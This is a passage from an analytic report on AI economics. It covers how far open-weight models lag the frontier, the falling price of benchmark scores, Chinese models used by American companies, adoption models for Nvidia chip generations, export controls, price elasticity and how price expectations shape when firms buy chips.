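If the budget gap is 100-fold, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, then G is 4.2 and the lag is 4.61 / 1.44, or about 3.2 years. The other two rates below are Scher's median and weighted average for catch-up progress.

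| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined gain per year | Lag with a 100-fold gap | Lag with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | 19 months |
| 16-fold | 22-fold | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 84-fold | 1.0 year | 6 months |

The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays constant. If the budget doubled every year, the 3.2-year lag would shrink to 2.2 years. The formula also assumes that followers get new chips and methods as soon as they exist, that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, and that training takes no time. Export controls, trade secrets and a three-month training run would lengthen the lag.

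### How far behind open-weight models are

Measured lags are much shorter than the lag the formula gives for a 100-fold gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

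Extending a short trend can be misleading. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the lags on one benchmark and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3. The post presented this result as a joke, then checked 18 benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, the gap was still three months on that date.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. It combines many benchmarks into one index and resamples the scores to estimate their uncertainty. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model instead needed a higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

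The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag about as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer than any of these figures.

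The developers of these open models have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Estimates of the training compute for individual models differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI roughly estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

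With a tenfold gap, the formula gives lags of 19, 9 and 6 months. The measured lags of about three to ten months are clearly too short for the slowest rate. Lags measured on private benchmarks fit the two faster rates fairly well, but the shortest lags are hard to explain with any of the three. A four-month lag would require efficiency to grow 1,000-fold a year. More likely, followers have increased their budgets and tuned their models to public benchmarks.

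Someone who only wants to use a model can download an equivalent one once a richer developer releases it, typically within a year of the leader's release. The formula is therefore most useful for people or groups who need to train their own models, perhaps because nobody will release one with the capability they want.

People with a single gaming GPU wait a little longer for frontier capabilities than those who can run the largest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with those that fit on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a card that costs under $2,500. The smaller models lagged by 6 to 7 months on three measures and by 12 months on a fourth, which is based on users' votes between competing answers. Epoch AI had not updated this estimate by the end of October 2026, and it warns that small models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks.

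Memory is the main limit on the size of the models that consumer graphics cards can run. The RTX 5090 has about 30 gigabytes, of which Epoch AI set aside 9 for the text being processed and other overhead. The rest holds roughly 40 billion parameters if developers compress each one to about half a byte. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gigabytes for the text alone, which would lower the limit to around 25 billion parameters.

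### The falling price of a given test score

Most users never train or host a model, so efficiency gains reach them mainly through the prices providers charge. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three other researchers at MIT measured how fast these prices fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They combined archived token prices from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

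Multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token gives the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is a better measure than the token price alone. In a hypothetical example, an older model completes a test with 1 million tokens at $10 per million, and a newer one gets the same score with 5 million tokens at $1 per million. The token price has fallen by 90%, but the cost of the test has only halved, from $10 to $5.

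The researchers then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

ln P = β₀ + β₁ ln(S/(1 − S)) + β₂t

P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the model's score as a fraction, and t is the time in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. For GPQA-Diamond it was about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The main analysis excluded any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

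To separate the causes, the researchers estimated the trend again for open-weight models alone. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Dividing the decline in these prices by the improvement in hardware gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. The last row below is the decline for all models divided by the decline for open-weight models.

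| Yearly price reduction | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Hardware (assumed) | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition and other causes | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for algorithms runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on GPQA-Diamond, and the data for SWE-bench Verified are too sparse to establish that the price of a given score fell at all. The result also depends on excluding uncompetitive models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The researchers suggest that many developers were optimizing for other goals, such as speed.

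The hardware adjustment is questionable too. The researchers cited Rahman for their assumption that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, but Rahman found that performance per dollar rose by 30%, so costs fell by 23%. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic estimate on GPQA-Diamond to 3.5-fold. However, the estimate could be too high for another reason. The study ended just after H100 rents reached their October 2025 low, and if rents fell faster than the long-run hardware trend during the study, a temporary glut of chips produced some of the apparent algorithmic progress.

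Despite these problems, other researchers have used the estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it half the weight in a combined estimate of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that efficiency in running models is the ideal measure. The paper divides the other half among three alternatives.

### Why prices fall unevenly and spending still rises

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found that token prices for a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The MIT researchers attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly to starting later, after what may have been an unusually fast initial decline. They also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

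The first model to reach a high score is often large and expensive, which leaves much room to cut costs. Developers have already removed much of the waste from models at the low end. Distillation may also explain some of the differences between subjects. As the R1 models illustrate, a small model can keep most of a large one's skill at mathematics but loses much more of its performance on science questions, which require more factual knowledge.

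Competition adds to the unevenness. On AIME, prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as prices for open-weight models, which suggests that sellers of closed models cut their margins. They can do this only until those margins are gone, so forecasters should not assume the 11.7-fold rate will last for many years.

The cost of running the top-scoring model on the three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because leading models were larger and used more reasoning tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as many tokens, that answer costs ten times as much. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond disappears when the cost of running the test is held constant.

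Buyers also use more AI as it gets cheaper. If the price per token falls fivefold and a company finds new tasks that raise its use tenfold, its spending doubles. Worldwide, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Chinese models in American companies

Free model weights can spread through an industry without appearing in sales figures. After a seven-month investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that these models are already widely used but hard to track. The committees also concluded that companies choose them because they are cheap, customizable and nearly as good as the best American models.

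Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Alibaba released its first open Qwen models in 2023, so this is quick uptake for business software.

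Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a forecaster who measured adoption by developers' revenue would have missed their use of Chinese models. But the committees chose these two companies and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as case studies, so the findings don't measure what share of American firms use Chinese models. In the parts of the investigation that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

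The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. The comparison probably exaggerates how hard it is to switch models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if the developer stops releasing new ones, though it would fall behind competitors with newer models. The committees note that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

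Their security claims are more contested. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Independent estimates put open-weight models about six months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the older GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3 vary by task. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's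 Mythos 5, but on a test of exploiting them it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

The chairmen's argument also combines two different risks. One is that attackers will use the models, which they can do whether or not Airbnb uses them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards. The same would be true of the American open-weight models that the chairmen want developers to build.

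Open weights can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many more. Critics reply that criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

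The other risk is that a Chinese model will harm the company that adopts it. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China, but they warn that the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. A company cannot rule this out by running more of the same tests, so its decision depends largely on how much it trusts the developer and how much damage a compromised model could do. For example, a model that summarizes support calls can do less harm than one that writes code for a bank.

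## Adoption curves for successive chip generations

A company can download a new open-weight model in minutes, but it can use a new chip only after someone has made, sold and installed it. Forecasters of physical products usually start from an S-curve, in which the share of potential buyers who own the product rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once most of them own it.

### Two explanations for the same curve

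Under the contagion explanation, people buy because others have bought. They see the product at work, hear about it or fear falling behind. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass turned this idea into a formula. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, in years since launch. Those who have not yet bought do so at a yearly rate of

p + qF

Here p measures how often people buy for their own reasons, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence them. Solving for F gives

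F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. In 1990 Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged 213 earlier estimates and got p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which puts the peak at about 6.2 years.

In a market of 1,000 firms with these values, sales start at 30 a year. Once 100 firms have bought, the other 900 buy at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.068 per firm per year, which gives 61 sales a year. Sales peak at 111 a year when 460 firms have bought. They fall to 37 a year once 900 firms have bought, because only 100 potential buyers remain.

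Under the threshold explanation, which economists call the probit or rank model, buyers do not influence one another at all. Each firm has a highest price it would pay and buys when the price drops below it. A few firms would pay a great deal, most would pay a moderate amount and a few would pay almost nothing, so a steadily falling price passes few thresholds at first, then many, then few. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve,

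F(t) = Φ((gt − d)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the yearly fall in the log price and s is the spread of the thresholds. The gap d is the log of the launch price divided by what the median firm would pay.

Suppose the rent for a fixed amount of computing starts at 14 times what the median firm would pay and falls by 33% a year, so g is about 0.4. Suppose also that s is 1.4, so a firm one standard deviation above the median would pay four times as much as the median firm.

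| Years since launch | Contagion (Bass) | Falling price (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 23% | 23% |
| 6 | 44% | 43% |
| 8 | 65% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 83% |

Nobody could tell the two explanations apart from sales data like these. Their forecasts differ only if the price stops falling. If the price stayed at its year-four level, the Bass model would still predict 44% adoption by year six, while the threshold model would predict 23%.

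Demand for computing kept growing in 2026 even as GPU rents rose. This doesn't favor contagion as an explanation, because coding agents had made computing more valuable to many firms and so raised the prices they would pay.

Personal computers fit the threshold explanation fairly well. In *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, Copeland and Shapiro (2010) combined American retail sales from 2001 to 2009 with household surveys. High-income households tended to buy a new model early, and low-income households later, at a lower price. But sales of a single model did not follow an S-curve. PC makers sold 64% of a model's units by its second month on the market and close to 90% by its third. Buyers already knew what a PC was, so they had little to learn from one another.

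Apple had sold only 38% of a model's units by the third month, and it kept its prices nearly flat. Copeland and Shapiro attribute the difference from PC makers mainly to competition. A PC maker lost most of its pricing power as soon as a rival shipped a better machine, so it cut the price and soon released a new model, whereas Apple had no close rival. When Copeland and Shapiro fitted an economic model to the PC market and then changed only the number of sellers to one, the results closely matched Apple's record.

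Like Apple, Nvidia does little to attract new buyers by cutting the prices of old products. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's purchase price fell by less than a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Forecasters should therefore expect most new buyers to arrive with new generations of chips.

### Overlapping generations

In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass extended the Bass model to products that replace one another, and first fitted it to memory chips. For three generations, the sales rates are

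S₁ = F₁m₁(1 − F₂)

S₂ = F₂(m₂ + F₁m₁)(1 − F₃)

S₃ = F₃(m₃ + F₂(m₂ + F₁m₁))

Each F is a Bass curve that is zero until its generation launches. The number m₁ is the sales rate that the first generation would eventually reach if nothing replaced it, and m₂ and m₃ are the extra demand that the later generations create. Norton and Bass used the same p and q for every generation, so a forecaster can estimate them from old chips and apply them to a new one.

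Nvidia's A100 first shipped in 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and Blackwell chips in late 2024. For illustration, let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be 100,000, 300,000 and 600,000 chips a quarter, and let the launches be 2.5 and 2 years apart. The average values of p and q would make adoption far too slow for this market, so let p be 0.1 and q be 2. With these values, adoption is fastest 1.4 years after launch.

| Thousands of chips sold per quarter | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
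|---|---|---|---|
| At Blackwell's launch | 24 | 303 | 0 |
| One year later | 4 | 287 | 251 |
| Two years later | 0 | 96 | 756 |

The equations divide Blackwell's sales between new demand and upgraders. After one year, new demand accounts for F₃m₃, or 153,000 of the 251,000 chips. The other 98,000 go to customers who would otherwise have bought an H100 or A100.

The equations describe sales, but a company that switches its purchases to Blackwell usually keeps its H100s. The installed base each quarter is the previous quarter's total plus new shipments, minus the chips that owners retire. In the example, H100 sales fall by two-thirds in two years, but the number of H100s in use keeps growing unless owners retire more than 96,000 a quarter.

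Owners keep old chips for years. According to the think tank IFP, developers have used each chip generation to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still consisted mainly of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

Researchers outside the leading companies switch even later. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted citations of AI chips in research papers, and the six-year-old A100 still led with 15,327, about the same as a year earlier. Citations of the H100 and its successor, the H200, had more than doubled to 9,823, while Blackwell chips had only 902. These counts lag behind actual use because papers come out months after the experiments, and a citation could stand for one chip or thousands.

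### Counting chips by generation

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers Nvidia's from its revenue. It splits Nvidia's AI computing revenue for each quarter among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, then divides each amount by an estimated average price. In the spring of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a weakened chip designed for China. At Epoch AI's average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. With Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $13,000, the estimate ranges from 354,000 to 460,000 chips.

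Nvidia disclosed its total shipments through October 2025, which provides a rare check on the method. The table excludes chips sold to China and counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, the ratio that Cottier and Bye (2026) use in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

| Shipments through October 2025 | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, Nvidia's count | 4 million | 3 million |
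| Chips, Epoch AI's estimate | 4.3 million | 2.5 million |
| H100-equivalents, Nvidia's count | 4 million | 7.5 million |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate | 4.3 million | 6.4 million |

Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Nvidia's count. Epoch AI may have overestimated the average price or assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Either way, within a year of its launch Blackwell had overtaken Hopper in capacity but not in number of chips.

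These counts include delivered chips that are not yet running, and they do not subtract retired ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that retirements matter little while sales grow so fast. Indeed, if the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up at most about 6% of its capacity.

Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the latest data show slower growth. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. It may already be close to doing so, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Using 3.3-fold annual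 growth instead of 2.5-fold would more than double a forecast of total compute three years ahead.

Li's main finding is that capacity for running AI agents grew much faster, by 4.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which a count of H100-equivalents doesn't measure. Anyone who uses that count to forecast the use of agents will therefore underestimate how much capacity the switch to new generations has added.

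### Testing the models on Blackwell

Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, and nearly 70% of its data center compute revenue in the next quarter. The B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, first shipped in mid-2025 and made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by October. By comparison, Blackwell took a full year to reach 46% of chip sales in the invented example, which already assumed a high q.

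A forecaster could fit these numbers with an even larger imitation coefficient, q, but q would no longer measure imitation. Cloud companies could tell that a B300 was better than a B200 without watching one another. Nvidia decided which chips to make, and customers who wanted large numbers soon bought what it was making.

Sales of Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) rose in the quarter after Nvidia called the move to Blackwell nearly complete, because customers who could not get enough new chips bought old ones as well. This also departs from the Norton–Bass model, in which a generation that most customers have already adopted can only lose sales as the next one spreads.

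### Why early forecasts are too low

Forecasting total sales with the Bass model requires an estimate of m, the size of the final market. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that early estimates of m are systematically too low. The estimated market was often only slightly larger than the number of people who had already bought. As later data came in, the estimate of m rose and the estimate of q, the imitation coefficient, fell.

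The formula explains why. If N firms have bought so far, the number of new buyers per year is

pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m

Early on, market size affects the curve's shape almost entirely through the last term, which is tiny when N is small. The market of 1,000 firms starts with 30 buyers a year, as does a market of 2,000 firms with a p of 0.015 and a q of 0.365. When 100 firms have bought in each, the smaller market adds 61 buyers a year and the larger one 63. No real sales data are precise enough to detect that difference, and most of Epoch AI's chip estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. The rates are 110 and 159 when 500 firms have bought, but that is already half of the smaller market.

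Accelerators are a recent example of how wrong such forecasts can be. Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster had seen yearly growth in new capacity slow from sixfold to 2.5-fold and fitted a logistic curve, an S-curve whose growth rate falls in proportion to how close it is to its ceiling. Because growth had fallen by about half in logarithmic terms, the forecaster would have concluded that additions were halfway to their ceiling and could double only once more. Instead, additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, increasing more than sixfold in two years.

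Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may again be just a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

### When shipments measure supply

All of these models use sales to measure demand, but during a shortage sales are limited by how many chips manufacturers can make. Suppose customers want 1 million chips in the first year, 3 million in the second and 9 million in the third, while factories can make 1, 2 and 4 million. Sales double each year, and a forecaster who has only the sales data can't tell that demand is tripling. If demand stays at 9 million in the fourth year and factories make 8 million, sales double again even though demand has stopped growing.

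*Ways to think about token pricing*, by the technology analyst Evans, describes the accelerator market as short of capacity since 2022. In 2026 some AI companies rationed their products. Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant surged.

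The three most important bottlenecks are advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit; high-bandwidth memory; and electricity. The chips that Epoch AI had counted by early 2026 could draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Servers, cooling and other overhead roughly double the chips' power draw.

Forecasters can therefore start from the bottlenecks. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a LessWrong post, used the expected output of two packaging processes to divide Nvidia's 2025 sales into 2 million Hopper and 5 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure was almost certainly too high, because Nvidia had shipped 3 million by the end of October and would have had to ship another 2 million in two months. The revenue forecast behind the post did better. It put data center revenue at $177 billion for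 the fiscal year ending in January 2026, and Nvidia had earned $131 billion after three quarters. Knowing the bottleneck helped less with the number of chips, which depends on how quickly a new production line increases its output.

Bottlenecks can also clear suddenly. Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Because the newer TPUs were also faster, the computing capacity shipped doubled in three months to 2 million H100-equivalents, which no model of gradual imitation would have predicted.

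### A market with few buyers

S-curves are smooth because they average over many independent decisions. If 1,000 firms have equal budgets and each budget varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 50%, total spending varies by only 1.6%. If five companies instead split 71% of all purchases equally, with the same variation in each budget, total spending varies by about 16%. That 71% is close to the five large cloud companies' share of AI compute.

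Even that is probably too low, because the five companies react to the same news and to one another. If they all cut their budgets by a third, total spending would fall by 24% at once. A forecaster would do better to study each company's announced spending plans than to fit a curve to their combined purchases. A curve is more useful for the thousands of smaller firms that rent chips.

Those plans also depend on what each company expects future chips to cost and to do, which an S-curve leaves out.

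### Export controls and the Horinger data center

Since 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators companies may sell to China. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the rules. It sold the A800 and H800 until a ban in October 2023, and the H20 from February 2024 until a ban in April 2025. Chips made for China made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal.

The US government stopped sales of the H20 after the chip had been spreading for a year. A forecaster who fitted the Norton–Bass equations to those sales would wrongly conclude that customers had moved to something better. Governments can also loosen controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a recent proposal to do so would shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If Chinese customers with pent-up demand could suddenly buy better chips, sales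 would probably jump instead of following an S-curve.

China's own chips have not filled the gap. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI studied a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. They identified the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

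By this method, the three buildings in operation held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, so the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power.

That comparison, from early November 2026, is already out of date. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger's estimated capacity had fallen from 7% of the American site's to 5.5%. Even the top of Horinger's interval would be less than 10% of the American site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow by only 74% by early 2028, to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

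Comparing the largest data center in each country exaggerates the gap between the countries, though. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a sevenfold difference, half the 14-fold gap between the two data centers. Chinese companies may spread their chips across more sites.

China's small share is due to limited supply, not weak demand. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China has plenty of electricity. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which export controls also restrict.

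Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. The gap in total computing output would therefore narrow only about twofold, compared with more than sixfold for memory, so a forecast based on memory alone would greatly overstate how quickly China catches up.

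### Does cheaper computing raise total spending?

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is ε, a 1% price cut raises the quantity bought by about ε%, and total spending is proportional to

P^(1 − ε)

where P is the price. Spending rises when prices fall if ε is greater than 1, and falls if it is less. The first case is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

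| Elasticity | Quantity after a 33% price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +49% | No change |
| 1.5 | +82% | +22% |
| 3 | +232% | +123% |

The elasticity can change as a technology spreads. In the earlier threshold example, if each firm rents the same amount of computing, the elasticity starts at 1.6, drops below 1 in the fourth year and reaches 0.2 by the tenth. At first, cheaper computing raises total spending because each price cut brings in many new firms relative to the few that already rent. Later price cuts mostly give existing customers a discount. The elasticity would fall more slowly if firms found new uses for the cheaper computing.

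Dividing the growth in computing by the fall in its price is not a reliable way to estimate the elasticity of demand. Between 2022 and 2025, capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, and the price of a unit of performance has recently fallen by about 33% a year, which would imply a very high elasticity of 3. From October 2025 to March 2026, H100 rents rose 38% while the supply of computing kept growing, so the same method would imply that customers wanted more computing because it cost more. In both periods, ChatGPT, coding agents and other new products had increased how much computing people wanted to buy at any given price. Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 mainly to sudden demand from a single use, software development.

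Researchers can get closer to the true elasticity by studying the prices of individual AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Its preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity is just above 1. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports a much weaker relation across models. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

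The second figure is probably far too low for a forecast, because expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price on demand. The first has errors in both directions. When one model gets cheaper, some of its new use comes from competing models, which makes demand for AI as a whole look more elastic than it is. But companies need months or years to build products around cheaper AI, so long-run elasticity should be higher than short-run elasticity.

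If the price elasticity of demand for chips were 1.1, two years of 33% annual price cuts would raise total spending by only 8%. Nvidia's yearly revenue from AI computing rose ninefold in the two years to January 2025, from $11.3 billion to $102.3 billion. At that elasticity, falling prices would explain almost none of this growth, and a forecaster of chip spending should pay much more attention to how quickly people find new uses for AI.

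Elasticity also determines whether better algorithms help or hurt chip sales. Suppose a new method cuts both the computing needed for each task and its price to a third. If the elasticity is ε, customers then buy 3^ε times as many tasks, each of which needs a third of the computing, so total demand for computing changes by a factor of 3^(ε − 1). Demand rises by 12% if the elasticity is 1.1 and falls by 42% if it is 0.5.

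## How differing expectations change the timing of purchases

A firm that expects chips to become much cheaper has a reason to delay buying them, even if today's chips would more than pay for themselves. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 essay, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). Buyers' expectations often explain slow adoption that can look irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay as it is. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for this argument.

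### When it pays to wait

Consider a firm that wants one chip, which would last indefinitely and be worth v a year to the firm. The chip costs P today, and the firm expects the price to fall by a fraction g over the next year. If the firm waits a year, it loses v. But it also earns interest of rP on the money it has kept, and then pays gP less for the chip. It should therefore buy once

v ≥ (r + g)P

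Suppose two firms would each gain $12,000 a year from a $30,000 chip, and the interest rate is 10%. The first expects the chip's price to fall by 20% a year, so it needs an annual gain of at least $9,000 to justify buying now, and it buys. The second expects a fall of 40% a year, which raises its threshold to $15,000, so it waits until the price reaches $24,000. If the firms compared the chip's lifetime benefits with its price but didn't consider delaying, the threshold would be the interest rate times the price (rP), or $3,000, and both would buy now.

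The H100's price history shows how hard it is to know which firm is right. The chip's typical price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. By waiting that year, the second firm would have saved $5,000, including interest, and lost $12,000. In 2025 it could have bought Blackwell chips instead. If a B200 costs $32,000 and does the work of 2.5 H100s, the computing capacity of one H100 then cost about $12,800, so the second year of waiting would have saved $18,000 and lost another $12,000. Over the two years, waiting cost only about $1,000 more than it saved, but a firm that gave up waiting and bought in 2024 would have been $7,000 worse off than one that bought at the start. Because prices fall in steps as new generations arrive, a buyer's guess about the date of the next step matters as much as its guess about the average rate of decline.

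### An S-curve from beliefs alone

Disagreement about future prices can produce an S-curve even if firms are otherwise identical and never influence one another. Suppose 1,000 firms would each gain $7,500 a year from the chip, and its price falls by 20% every year. Their forecasts of the annual price drop follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each firm never changes its forecast and buys once the price is low enough.

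| Year | Price | Largest expected yearly fall among buyers | Share of firms that have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | $24,000 | 21% | 19% |
| 2 | $19,200 | 29% | 46% |
| 3 | $15,360 | 39% | 81% |
| 4 | $12,288 | 51% | 98% |

The earlier threshold model gave a similar curve, but its firms differed in how much the product was worth to them, whereas here they differ only in what they expect.

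Real firms would probably notice that the price was falling by 20% a year. If they all adopted that figure after the first year, everyone's threshold would drop to $7,200 and the remaining firms would all buy at once. Disagreement about future prices spreads purchases over time, so a forecaster should watch for events that make firms' expectations more alike, such as the launch of a new chip at a surprising price.

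### Waiting for evidence and for the next version

The rule so far assumes that the firm knows what the technology is worth. Richard Jensen dropped this assumption in a 1982 model, which Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains in a survey of the field. The firm starts with some degree of confidence that the technology is profitable, and then sees a series of good and bad signals, such as the results of trials. After n signals, k of them good, the odds that the technology is profitable are

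prior odds × (θ₁/θ₀)^k × ((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀))^(n − k)

where θ₁ is the chance of a good signal if the technology is profitable and θ₀ the chance if it is not. The firm adopts once its confidence passes a threshold.

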